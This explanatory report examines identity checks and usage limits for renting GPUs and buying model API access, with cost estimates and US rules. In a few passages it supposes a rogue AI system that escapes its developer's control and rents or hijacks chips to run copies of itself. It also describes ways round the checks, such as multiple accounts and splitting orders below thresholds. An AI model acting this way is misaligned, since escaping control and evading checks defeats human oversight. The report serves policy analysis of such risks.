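# Identity checks and usage limits for buyers of rented GPUs and AI model access

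## What is being sold, and the case for checking the buyer

A seller of AI chips or AI models that applies identity checks and usage limits finds out who each customer is, looks at how the customer pays, and caps how much the customer may use. Sellers already do some of this to stop fraud and share out scarce capacity. Some researchers and officials want them to go further and adopt the customer checks that banks use against money laundering, to keep large amounts of computing from people who would do serious harm with it. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such a scheme for rented chips in 2023. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes two versions of the idea, one in which cloud companies check the AI developers who rent their machines and one in which AI companies check the people who use their models.

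### Two ways to buy inference

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets during training. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. Inference needs specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for as long as the model is in use.

GPU rental means hiring those chips by the hour from a cloud company or a marketplace. The renter gets a bare machine. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offers one with eight Nvidia chips and 2.1 terabytes of GPU memory, and recommends it for training and running models with trillions of parameters. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte, so a single machine could hold it. According to AWS's documentation, the customer maintains the operating system and installs the software, so the customer also chooses the model. It might be an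 open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, or a stolen copy of a model that its developer never released. The chips can run either, and the developer has no part in the transaction.

A model API (application programming interface) is a service through which a company runs its own model and answers requests from customers' programs. The parameters stay with the seller. The customer sends and receives text and pays by the token, a small piece of text that is often a word or part of one. The AI company Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists a price of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Reading a page of that length therefore costs about two cents, and writing one costs about ten.

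To buy either product, a customer opens an account, which the seller uses to record what the customer owes. A model API customer also gets an API key, a secret string that the customer's programs send with each request. The seller's computers use the key to find the account and charge it. The key doesn't identify the person behind the request, so anyone with a copy can use it.

Most sellers also set rate limits, which cap how much one account may use in a given time. For rented chips, these are usually called quotas. Anthropic sets rate limits to mitigate misuse and manage capacity, according to its *Rate limits* page. The limits apply to each customer organisation as a whole, and many new customers start at a lower level. Anthropic also caps monthly spending, from $500 in its lowest standard tier to $200,000 in the highest tier with a published cap.

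### What each seller can see

The two sellers know very different things about their customers. AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* distinguish account information, such as names, phone numbers, email addresses and billing details, from customer content, which covers software, data and the results of computation. AWS holds the account information and promises not to look at the content without the customer's agreement, except to prevent fraud and abuse or to obey the law. But it also states that no person or system has any way to log in to its rented servers or read their memory, where a model is held while it runs.

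*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assesses how easily customers could falsify each kind of data held by sellers of rented chips. Customers can spoof much of the personal information, including names, billing addresses and internet addresses. They can hardly alter the billing record of which chips they used and for how many hours. They could disguise patterns of power and network use, but probably at some loss of performance. Sellers typically cannot inspect customers' code and data. This is a problem for anyone who wants to check buyers, because sellers have more reliable information about how much a customer used than about who the customer is.

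Adding up a customer's use is simple. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula, which goes back to Heim and colleagues:

*Compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips*

Suppose a customer rents 100 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40 percent of that capacity. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is roughly 10^23 operations. The seller can calculate this from its own logs and invoices without opening the customer's files.

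Working out what kind of job the chips did is harder, though the methods are improving. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces from seventeen open-weight language models and twenty-five non-AI programs. Using power draw alone, they distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in the classifier's training data. It is uncertain how well such results would hold for customers who disguise their work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically tested classifiers of cloud workloads against such customers. Even a perfect classifier would label both a hospital's chatbot and a stolen model as inference.

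A seller might instead look for unusual amounts or patterns of inference. More inference brings better results in jobs such as searching code for vulnerabilities, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that such misuse would probably not stand out from ordinary heavy use.

The seller of a model API is much better placed to see how customers use it, since every request passes through its own computers in readable form. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may contain customers' prompts and the model's responses. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this exemption for particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic reports banning 11.4 million accounts across its services between January and June 2026, though one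 person can open several accounts. Banned users lodged 398,000 appeals and won 42,000.

A model API seller sees more of what its customers do than a chip seller does, so it can intervene in more ways. It can close an account, refuse a single request or withdraw the model from everyone. A chip seller can cut off an account very easily, as Heim and colleagues observe, but it cannot currently block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. It therefore has to rely mainly on deciding whom to serve and how much.

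### Checks borrowed from banking

The banking duty behind these proposals goes by the name of know-your-customer, or KYC. Its international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that writes rules against money laundering. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the text as its Caribbean sister body publishes it, opens by prohibiting anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names. The bank's work then has four steps:

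1. Identify the customer, by asking who it is.
2. Verify the answer against reliable, independent documents or data.
3. Find the beneficial owner, the human being who in the end owns or controls a customer that is a company.
4. Keep monitoring the account, and compare what happens in it with what the bank knows of the customer.

The official text treats identifying and verifying the customer as one measure. It separately lists the duty to understand what the account is for, which the bank needs in order to judge whether later activity fits. A bank that cannot complete these steps must turn the customer away or end the relationship. Countries may let a bank finish verification after the account opens, where business requires it, but the bank must then manage the risk, for instance by limiting the number and size of transactions until verification is complete. A low starting limit for new model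 API customers works in much the same way.

Identifying the beneficial owner is the loosest step. The Bank for International Settlements quotes a broad definition that includes anyone on whose behalf someone else conducts a transaction. The US rule is narrower. Banks must record everyone who owns 25 percent or more of a company, plus one person who runs it, according to the *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office. If a company has five equal shareholders, each owns only 20 percent, so the bank has to record only the person who runs it. A company may not name a nominee as its owner, but the bank may rely on what the company tells it unless the bank has reason to doubt the information.

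Identity verification, which matches a person to a document or record, is only one of the four steps of KYC, though people often use "KYC" for any request to see a passport. A company that compares a selfie with a driving licence on its website has completed that step, but it has not asked who owns the customer's business and may never look at the account again.

Account screening differs from both in that the seller judges how risky an account is from signals such as address, device, payment and behaviour, and may never learn the customer's name. *Identity Proofing Requirements*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends checking several such signals in addition to verifying identity: how long a phone number or email account has existed, whether a postal address is a virtual mailbox, whether the same device keeps appearing under new names, and how fast transactions follow one another.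 Screening and identity verification catch different people. Screening may flag a newcomer with a genuine passport but pass an old, quiet account whose owner the seller can't identify.

### Four unwelcome buyers

The checks have to work against buyers who differ a good deal in what they lack and what they can hide.

An anonymous individual has money and an email address but will not give a name. The motive may be harmless, such as a wish for privacy, but the seller cannot tell. This is the easiest buyer for an identity check to handle, because the person must either identify themselves or leave.

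A criminal group has more money and some patience, and it is willing to use false papers. Heim and colleagues suggest that sellers may need what banks call enhanced due diligence for well-resourced customers who hide their identity. This can go as far as commissioning an intelligence report on the customer.

A law or a contract may also bar a company from buying. The US Department of Commerce keeps an Entity List of organisations that it restricts on national security grounds. Anthropic's contract allows it to ban an account created from a country it does not serve. A barred company is usually a real business with real documents and employees, so it may well pass a check of its papers. The seller's difficulty is connecting an unfamiliar subsidiary or partner with the name on the list.

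The last buyer is a rogue AI system, one that acts outside the control of its developer and any authorised operator. It might buy inference to run copies of itself or to get work done. It has no face or passport of its own, which would probably stop it from passing any serious identity check but not from buying where the seller asks only for a working means of payment.

### The case for the checks, in six premises

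The claim that checks could deny large amounts of inference to one of these buyers rests on six premises:

1. The buyer must rent the capacity it needs.
2. Every seller it could use applies the checks.
3. A check ties an account to a real person or firm.
4. One buyer cannot appear as many.
5. The account holder is the one using the capacity.
6. The seller acts before the buyer has what it came for.

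"Rent" here covers model APIs as well as chips. If all six premises hold for a buyer, that buyer does not get access. Each premise can hold for some buyers and not others, and some are more likely to fail for one product than for the other.

Checks by sellers don't reach a buyer that owns its chips, and a buyer who needs only a little inference may be able to run a small open-weight model on hardware at home. The case for checks therefore concerns large amounts of rented computing. Among buyers who must rent, the capacity of the least strict seller matters more than the strictness of the average one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes customer checks as technically straightforward for any single provider, but difficult across providers, because a customer refused by one can spread its work over several others or over several countries.

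Sellers verify identities and search for owners to tie accounts to real people or firms, but false or borrowed documents defeat these checks. Even a buyer's own valid documents don't show how many accounts it controls. A buyer can get around any per-account limit by posing as many buyers, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. With ten accounts, it can use ten times the limit. A buyer can also divide its use among several sellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that sellers would probably need to pool their records to catch this.

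A seller can verify its customer's identity and still serve someone else if the customer resells its access or has an API key stolen. The beneficial-owner concept covers this hidden user in principle, but a seller who sees only a key or a login has little information to identify them.

Whether a late ban helps depends on what the buyer wants. Nobody can take back an answer once the model has delivered it, so a ban that comes a week late does nothing about a job that took one night. But the same ban could do real damage to a rogue AI system that needs rented chips to keep running.

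If one premise fails, the case for checking buyers may be weaker but still hold. Even if one buyer can pose as ten, it still needs ten identities that pass and ten ways to pay, and it has to keep the accounts from resembling one another. That takes money and time, and every extra account is another chance for a mistake. If only the smaller sellers skip the checks, a buyer avoiding them is limited to those sellers' capacity. Checks can also be useful without blocking a sale, because records of who rented what help investigators after an incident, even when the seller suspected nothing at the time. How much a partial obstacle helps depends on the buyer. A few thousand dollars and a month's delay might stop an anonymous individual but would hardly trouble a large company.

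The checks also have drawbacks, whether or not they stop anyone. BlueDot Impact lists the expense to sellers, the barrier to some legitimate users, and the danger of attaching a verified name to what people tell an AI system in confidence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has argued that customer checks by cloud companies conflict with other regulation, such as privacy law. Honest customers would bear these burdens in full, so the case for the checks needs more than the possibility that they might hinder misuse.

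## How much inference a buyer would need, and what it costs

The first premise is that the buyer has to rent. This is obviously true for someone who wants ten thousand chips within days, but not for someone who just wants a chatbot at home. The point at which it becomes true depends on how much computing a copy of a model uses and what that computing costs.

### Chips for one copy

Take DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026 and updated in August. It has about 1.6 trillion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a profile by a firm that studies AI chips. The model uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, but it uses a different selection each time, so all of them have to sit in the chips' memory. The number of chips is then

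*Chips = (parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory) ÷ memory per chip*

rounded up. DeepSeek stores most of the parameters in half a byte each, which would make 800 GB, and most of the rest in a full byte. The actual file is about 893 GB, going by Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a guide to running the August version. The table divides that by the memory figures in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, for four Nvidia chips from oldest to newest.

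| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips to hold the parameters | Left for working memory on an eight-chip machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 12 | does not fit |
| H200 | 141 GB | 7 | 235 GB |
| B200 | 180 GB | 5 | 547 GB |
| B300 | 268 GB | 4 | 1,251 GB |

One standard machine is therefore enough, unless it is an H100 machine, in which case the buyer needs two.

Working memory holds the model's record of the text in each task, so the model does not have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. In Nvidia's setups, this memory has room for roughly 3.1 million tokens, enough for nearly fifty tasks of 64,000 tokens each, the typical length in Nvidia's tests.

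Bigger models need the newest machines, but one such machine can run something close to the best closed models of mid-2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,400 GB at half a byte each. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the model does not fit on an eight-chip B200 machine. Eight GB300s are enough, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from vLLM, an open-source project for running models. Moonshot AI's own model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, gives the model a score of 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

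### Tasks per copy

One copy of a model can work on many tasks at once. To write a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and if fifty tasks are each waiting for a token, much of that reading serves all fifty. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, gives figures for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on a rack of 72 chips. Reading the parameters takes about 0.87 milliseconds, however many tasks share the reading. Each further task adds about 0.0005 milliseconds, because the chips must also read that task's own working memory, so a hundred more tasks add only about 0.05 milliseconds.

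The saving stops once the chips are calculating all the time. In Epoch AI's idealised model, this happens at about 870 tasks per rack if each task has 8,000 tokens of text, and at about 130 if each has 25,000. Beyond that point, adding tasks only slows the others down.

Tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on real machines give very different counts:

- Nvidia's setups, with eight or sixteen chips, handled between four and ten long tasks at a time while writing at least 50 tokens a second for each.
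- Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, ran 32 requests at once on a B200 machine, at about 28 tokens a second each.
- Quilici and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of coding agents, which are models that work through a job in many steps and run programs along the way. They loaded 384 sessions onto eight B300s and 196 onto eight B200s.

Much of the variation in how many tasks a machine can handle at once comes from how fast each task has to run and how long its text is. Agent sessions reuse most of their text from one step to the next and presumably pause while a program runs, so a machine can handle far more of them than tasks that generate text continuously. A reasonable working estimate for a current machine is a few dozen continuous tasks or a few hundred agent sessions.

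### The price of three purchases

Rental prices have changed a lot in 2026. In June, the B200 was heading for $5.10 per chip-hour, up from $2.63, according to CFi.cn's *B200 rents jump 94%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. By 28 November, the B200 was at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The older H100 is much cheaper. In mid-October, one index of actual transactions put it at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One seller listed the H200 at $4.80 in early November, according to Spheron's *Deploy DeepSeek V4-Pro on GPU Cloud*.

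The next table multiplies these out for a day's rental. The $3 column is illustrative, but it falls between the two H100 prices.

| Purchase | Copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on H200s or B300s | Per day at $3 per chip-hour | Per day, H200 at $4.80 | Per day, B300 at $10.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips | 1 | $576 | $922 | $2,083 |
| 1,000 chips | 125 | $72,000 | $115,200 | $260,400 |
| 10,000 chips | 1,250 | $720,000 | $1,152,000 | $2,604,000 |

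The bottom two rows are less precise than they look, because a large customer would negotiate a price and, in a tight market, might not find the chips at any price. CFi.cn reported that all on-demand capacity was sold out in June.

Buying the same work through a model API can cost more or less than renting the machine, depending on the model. In Lambda's test, the B200 machine generated 912 tokens a second and processed about 3,650 input tokens a second, or 79 million output tokens and 315 million input tokens a day. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices of $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens, those tokens would cost about $5,700, compared with $1,828 to rent the machine for a day at the November price. The API bill for the same work as 1,000 chips would be about $709,000 a day, and for 10,000 chips it would be $7.1 million. The API buyer gets a better model, but the seller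 can read every request.

Open-weight models are much cheaper per token. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 in May, according to Epoch AI. Input tokens normally cost less, but even at the output price for both, the day's tokens would cost about $1,600, less than the rent. An API seller can fill its machines with many customers' requests, whereas a renter also pays for idle hours.

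A renter who keeps the chips fully used pays far less per token. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* records 71,955 tokens a second per chip on agent work, at 50 tokens a second for each user. At $10.85 an hour per chip, that is about four cents per million tokens. Most of these tokens are input, and the chips have already processed much of it at an earlier step, so the figure is not directly comparable with an API's price for new text. It does suggest that somebody running hundreds of agents day and night has a financial reason to rent chips, apart from any wish for privacy.

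### Set against the world's supply

Chips differ in computing power, so estimates of world supply use a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's value in this unit by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. A B200 or B300 counts as between two and three H100s.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts it at more than 15 million. Capacity has kept growing since, by 2.6 times in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (November 2026). If that pace held, the total would be about 40 million by the end of 2026.

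One thousand H100s are 0.006 percent of the older, smaller total of 17.1 million, and 10,000 are 0.06 percent. Ten thousand B300s would still be less than 0.2 percent. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has also used the scale of 10,000 H100-equivalents in discussing rogue AI systems. The figures in Voronoi's *Ranked* add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped by five chip makers in the last quarter of 2025, or 10,000 every five hours.

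These percentages make the buyer's task look easier than it is, because most of the world's chips are not available to new customers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025. They use many of these chips themselves or commit them to large customers. A new buyer depends on spare capacity in the rental market, which is far smaller and was fully taken in June.

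The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's November estimates. So each H100-equivalent in the world's stock could support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. A seller that keeps its chips up to date and caps customers at a fixed number of H100-equivalents may therefore be allowing considerably more agent work each year.

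### What a large seller would notice

An order for eight chips is ordinary. Amazon sells an eight-chip machine as a standard product, and $900 to $2,100 a day is a normal bill for a small software firm with a busy service. The API equivalent in the example above, $5,700 of Claude tokens a day, is also ordinary. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allows some of its engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, so nineteen such engineers could spend that much. It comes to about $170,000 a month, within the $200,000 monthly cap on Anthropic's highest standard tier.

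An order for 1,000 chips, by contrast, is worth $42 million a year at the H200 price and $95 million at the B300 price. Chips are so scarce that the seller would have to set the capacity aside, and its sales staff would very probably want to know who the customer was, whatever the law required. But the size of the order wouldn't look strange, because plenty of AI companies need that much.

At 10,000 chips, the customer would stand out at almost any seller, though mainly as a valuable account. The leading AI companies buy far more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 million a day, by Epoch AI's estimate. Ten thousand B300s would cost about 2.4 percent of that. Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee, already had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's record of the largest sites. The seller would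 therefore be used to orders of this size, but only from a few companies it knows well, so an order for 10,000 chips from an unknown firm would stand out.

A buyer can make a large job look small by spreading it over more time. Renting 1,000 H200s for a day provides the same number of chip-hours as renting one eight-H200 machine for 125 days, and at a constant price both cost $115,200. The second purchase would attract no attention. This works for jobs that can wait, such as searching a large body of code for flaws, but not for an attack that needs thousands of agents at once.

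### Ways to avoid renting

Buying the chips is much cheaper than renting in the long run, but it requires a large upfront payment and a long wait. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a B300 at $2.26 an hour for a company that buys in very large volume, about a fifth of the November rental price. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so one machine costs a few hundred thousand dollars and 1,000 chips cost tens of millions, before the building and the electricity. CFi.cn reported a wait of twelve to fifteen months for 1,000 GPUs.

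A barred company may have an easier route if its own country makes chips. According to Voronoi, Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, thirteen times the largest purchase considered here. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. A Chinese company that American sellers turn away can compete with other buyers for a share of this limited supply, which is not subject to American cloud companies' customer checks.

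People can also run small models on consumer machines without a seller's permission. A gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory can hold a model of about 30 billion parameters at half a byte each, with some memory left for running it. That is one-fiftieth the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model this small can draft scam messages in bulk and may be able to do more in a year, but it can't replace a large model on hard tasks. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters and would need about 142 GB, or six such cards, before counting working memory. Some hobbyists have linked as many as sixteen small desktop AI computers into one system, which can run roughly one copy of a large model, probably slowly.

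The remaining way is to hijack other people's machines, and its capacity is the hardest to estimate. An intruder who breaks into a company's AI server can run as much as someone renting it, which is one copy of a large model on each eight-chip machine. But the owner loses $900 to $2,100 worth of computing a day and needs the chips for its own work, so it has good reason to investigate why they are slow. To get 1,000 chips this way, an intruder would have to control 125 such machines at once without their owners noticing.

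Hijacked home computers are easier to find but poorly suited to large models. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on 24 GB cards would take at least 38 of them, and each new token would have to pass through every card in turn. If each hop across the internet took 30 milliseconds, a token would take more than a second. An answer of 10,000 tokens, which a rented machine can write in a few minutes, would take over three hours. The network could work on many answers at once, so its total output might still be significant, but it would be nearly useless for agents that take hundreds of steps. It would make more sense to run a separate copy of a small model on each computer.

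### Where the first premise holds

Nobody has to rent computing power to run a small model. Most individuals do have to rent to run one copy of a large model, because they don't have a few hundred thousand dollars to spend on a machine. A company or well-funded criminal group that is willing to buy a machine doesn't have to rent, and neither does an intruder who has found a suitable server.

The premise is much stronger at 1,000 chips. Anyone who doesn't already own that many and wants them within the year almost certainly has to rent them or buy the equivalent in tokens. At 10,000 chips, the premise holds for every individual and criminal group and fails mainly for large companies and governments, including the barred companies that can use chips from their own country.

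A rogue AI system probably depends on renting more than other buyers do. With enough money, it could buy chips, but it would need people to take delivery, house them and connect the power. Without such helpers, it could use only hijacked machines and whatever sellers will rent to it. But a single rented machine could run hundreds of its agents, and sellers have the least reason to examine an order that small.

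## Know-your-customer rules proposed for rented computing power

The second premise is that every seller the buyer could use applies the checks. Some sellers check customers voluntarily, but a buyer needs only one that doesn't, so a lot depends on whether the law requires checks. As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the EU or Britain appears to require companies that rent out AI chips to identify all their customers. The US government proposed a similar requirement in January 2024 but never brought it into force. Since 19 November 2026 it has had a narrower export rule, which requires data centres abroad to find out whether the companies they supply with large amounts of computing are Chinese or come from another country under a US arms embargo.

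### Bank checks for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), a proposal to the US government, is still the fullest plan for requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. At the time, American cloud companies had no obligation to do so before giving access to advanced chips. The scheme would apply only to sellers with enough chips to take a customer past a set threshold of computing, and they would have to check only customers who approach it. It might also extend to technology companies that use their own chips in-house.

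The threshold is a total number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it at the number used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached it. Government and industry would revise the threshold regularly. They might lower it if better algorithms made it possible to train an equally capable model with less computing, or raise it if society became better at coping with such models.

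Sellers can use their billing records to track how close a customer is to the threshold, because they charge by the chip-hour. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak of 10^15 operations per second performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a customer would reach the threshold after roughly 14 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 58 days. Many large customers state the total when they sign the contract, and the seller can run the checks then. For customers who buy more over time, the seller would keep a running total and begin the checks before they reached the threshold.

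A company that came under the scheme would hand over a good deal of paper:

- its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, articles of association and tax number
- the names of its directors, senior managers and board members
- for key staff and every beneficial owner, the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document
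- an outline of what it wants the computing for and, where relevant, details of anyone it sublets to.

The seller would check the customer's answers against government registers at home and abroad. It would then watch for changes, such as a project that grows larger than the customer described, or usage that looks like training when the customer said it was running a finished model.

The government would receive a report only when a customer matched a "high-risk" profile that officials had written. The profile could include being on the Entity List or a sanctions list, having strong links to a country of concern, using money from an unclear source, or requesting far more computing power than the leading models need. The seller would keep records on its other large customers, including those it turned away, in case investigators wanted them later.

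To have sellers refuse customers rather than only report them, Egan and Heim looked to a separate change in export law that would require companies on the Entity List to have a licence to rent computing above the threshold. They also thought the checks could help against an AI system that spreads like a computer worm and seeks chips to copy itself, because the seller would insist that its customer be a legitimate legal entity. But the scheme would require this check only for customers near the training scale of GPT-4, so it would not cover a rogue AI system renting one machine, or even a hundred.

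In 2024, Heim and colleagues, including Egan, proposed a wider role for sellers. They compared cloud companies to airlines, which by law keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse to board some people. A cloud company would protect its customers' models from theft and record how much computing power each one used. It would also verify customers' identities and some of their claims about their work, such as that a training run stayed below a reporting threshold. It would enforce the rules by restricting or cutting off access, which might mean refusing to run an unlicensed model or shutting down a worm-like AI system.

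Enforcement is the only one of these jobs that directly denies anyone inference. Verification gives the seller grounds to act, but a seller that keeps perfect records and has no duty to refuse will keep serving the customer. Heim and colleagues' plan also excludes services that offer access to a ready-made model. They wrote it for sellers whose customers decide what to run, so a buyer who wanted inference could avoid it by using a model API.

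### The rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024

On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would make part of this a legal requirement. The rule combined two presidential orders with rather different aims, according to *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, addressed foreign hackers who rent American servers to attack American targets. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, added a concern that foreigners might rent American chips to train dangerous models.

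The older order led to a proposal that every American seller of infrastructure as a service write a customer identification program and certify it to the department each year. Infrastructure as a service covers any rented computing on which customers can run software they choose, including a free trial of a small web server. Unlike the 2023 scheme, the proposal had no minimum size. It also wouldn't naturally cover a model API, because the seller has already chosen the software.

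The program would apply to foreign customers, so a seller would first have to establish whether each customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If any were not, the seller would collect names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, the means and source of payment, and the IP addresses the customer connected from, and would verify the customer's identity. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25 percent of the company or exercised substantial control over it. American banks use a similar test, and shell companies make both hard to apply in the same ways.

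A foreign buyer might also go through a foreign reseller of American cloud services. Under the proposal, the American company would have to ensure that its foreign resellers kept their own identification programs, and stop dealing with any that failed to do so.

The duty to report training runs came from the newer order, Executive Order 14110. If a foreign customer's purchase could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking, the seller would have to tell the department who the customer was and what it knew about the training. The order had set an interim threshold for such models of 10^26 operations, roughly five times the total used to train GPT-4. As with the 2023 scheme, the duty did not cover running a finished model.

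According to the law firm WSGR, the proposed rules would also have let the department block certain customers from American cloud services, or attach conditions to their use, if it believed they might use those services in malicious cyber activity. Sellers could have won an exemption from the identification program by showing that they ran a good program of their own for detecting and deterring abuse.

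The department closed its consultation on 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation worldwide, still lists the proposal as "processing consultation". AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, marks it as neither enacted nor finalised.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders behind the proposal, ending the mandate for reports on training runs. The other, Executive Order 13984, is still in force. A presidential notice of March 2026 lists it among the steps taken under a national emergency over cyberattacks and continues that emergency. The department could therefore probably still finish the customer identification program, without the part about AI training.

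### Export controls reach rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the U.S. Commerce Department, advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. A company in China that could not buy certain chips could still rent them in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

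Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sells Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

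In November 2026, the Bureau changed its approach with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which attaches a condition to the chips instead of declaring renting to be an export. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing to certain companies. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so exporters can't avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask.

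A data centre also needs a licence if it already has the chips and starts to serve such customers later. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Online shops and social media companies that use the chips to recommend products or posts are exempt.

Although the rule is about chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. A data centre in Thailand that rents a thousand chips to a company from Dubai must find out who owns that company.

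The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score on this measure is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. About 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, would reach the threshold.

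For inference, 760 chips is a lot. The H200 has the same score as the H100, so a company could rent 94 eight-chip H200 machines without exceeding the threshold, each running its own copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the November price, they would cost about $86,600 a day.

Chips in separate data centres count together only if the data centres are linked, meaning they share resources and balance work as a single whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether the Bureau might treat those sites as one. A barred company that rented 700 H100s at each of three unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold at all three, even though it had 2,100 chips in total. Splitting the chips this way would hinder inference very little, because separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, whereas training one large model requires chips that exchange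 data constantly.

The rule also appears to leave out data centres inside the United States. Its controls apply when chips leave the country or change hands abroad, so they would not cover a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the Bureau has considerably narrowed its old position on cloud computing but has not overturned it.

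The government can also impose customer checks through licences, one chip buyer at a time. When the Bureau agreed in January 2026 to consider sales to China of chips such as the H200 case by case, it asked that the receiving company have know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule extends the licence requirement to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can avoid the requirement by meeting reporting requirements. For other companies in those five countries, officials can now ask before the chips arrive who a data centre's customers will be, but they lose most of that leverage once the chips are running.

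### Bills in Congress, and the law elsewhere

The Remote Access Security Act would go further than the November rule by letting the Commerce Department control the rental itself. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), a foreign company would need an export licence to use controlled technology through a cloud network, just as it would to have the chips shipped. In principle, this requirement could apply to the use of a data centre in Virginia.

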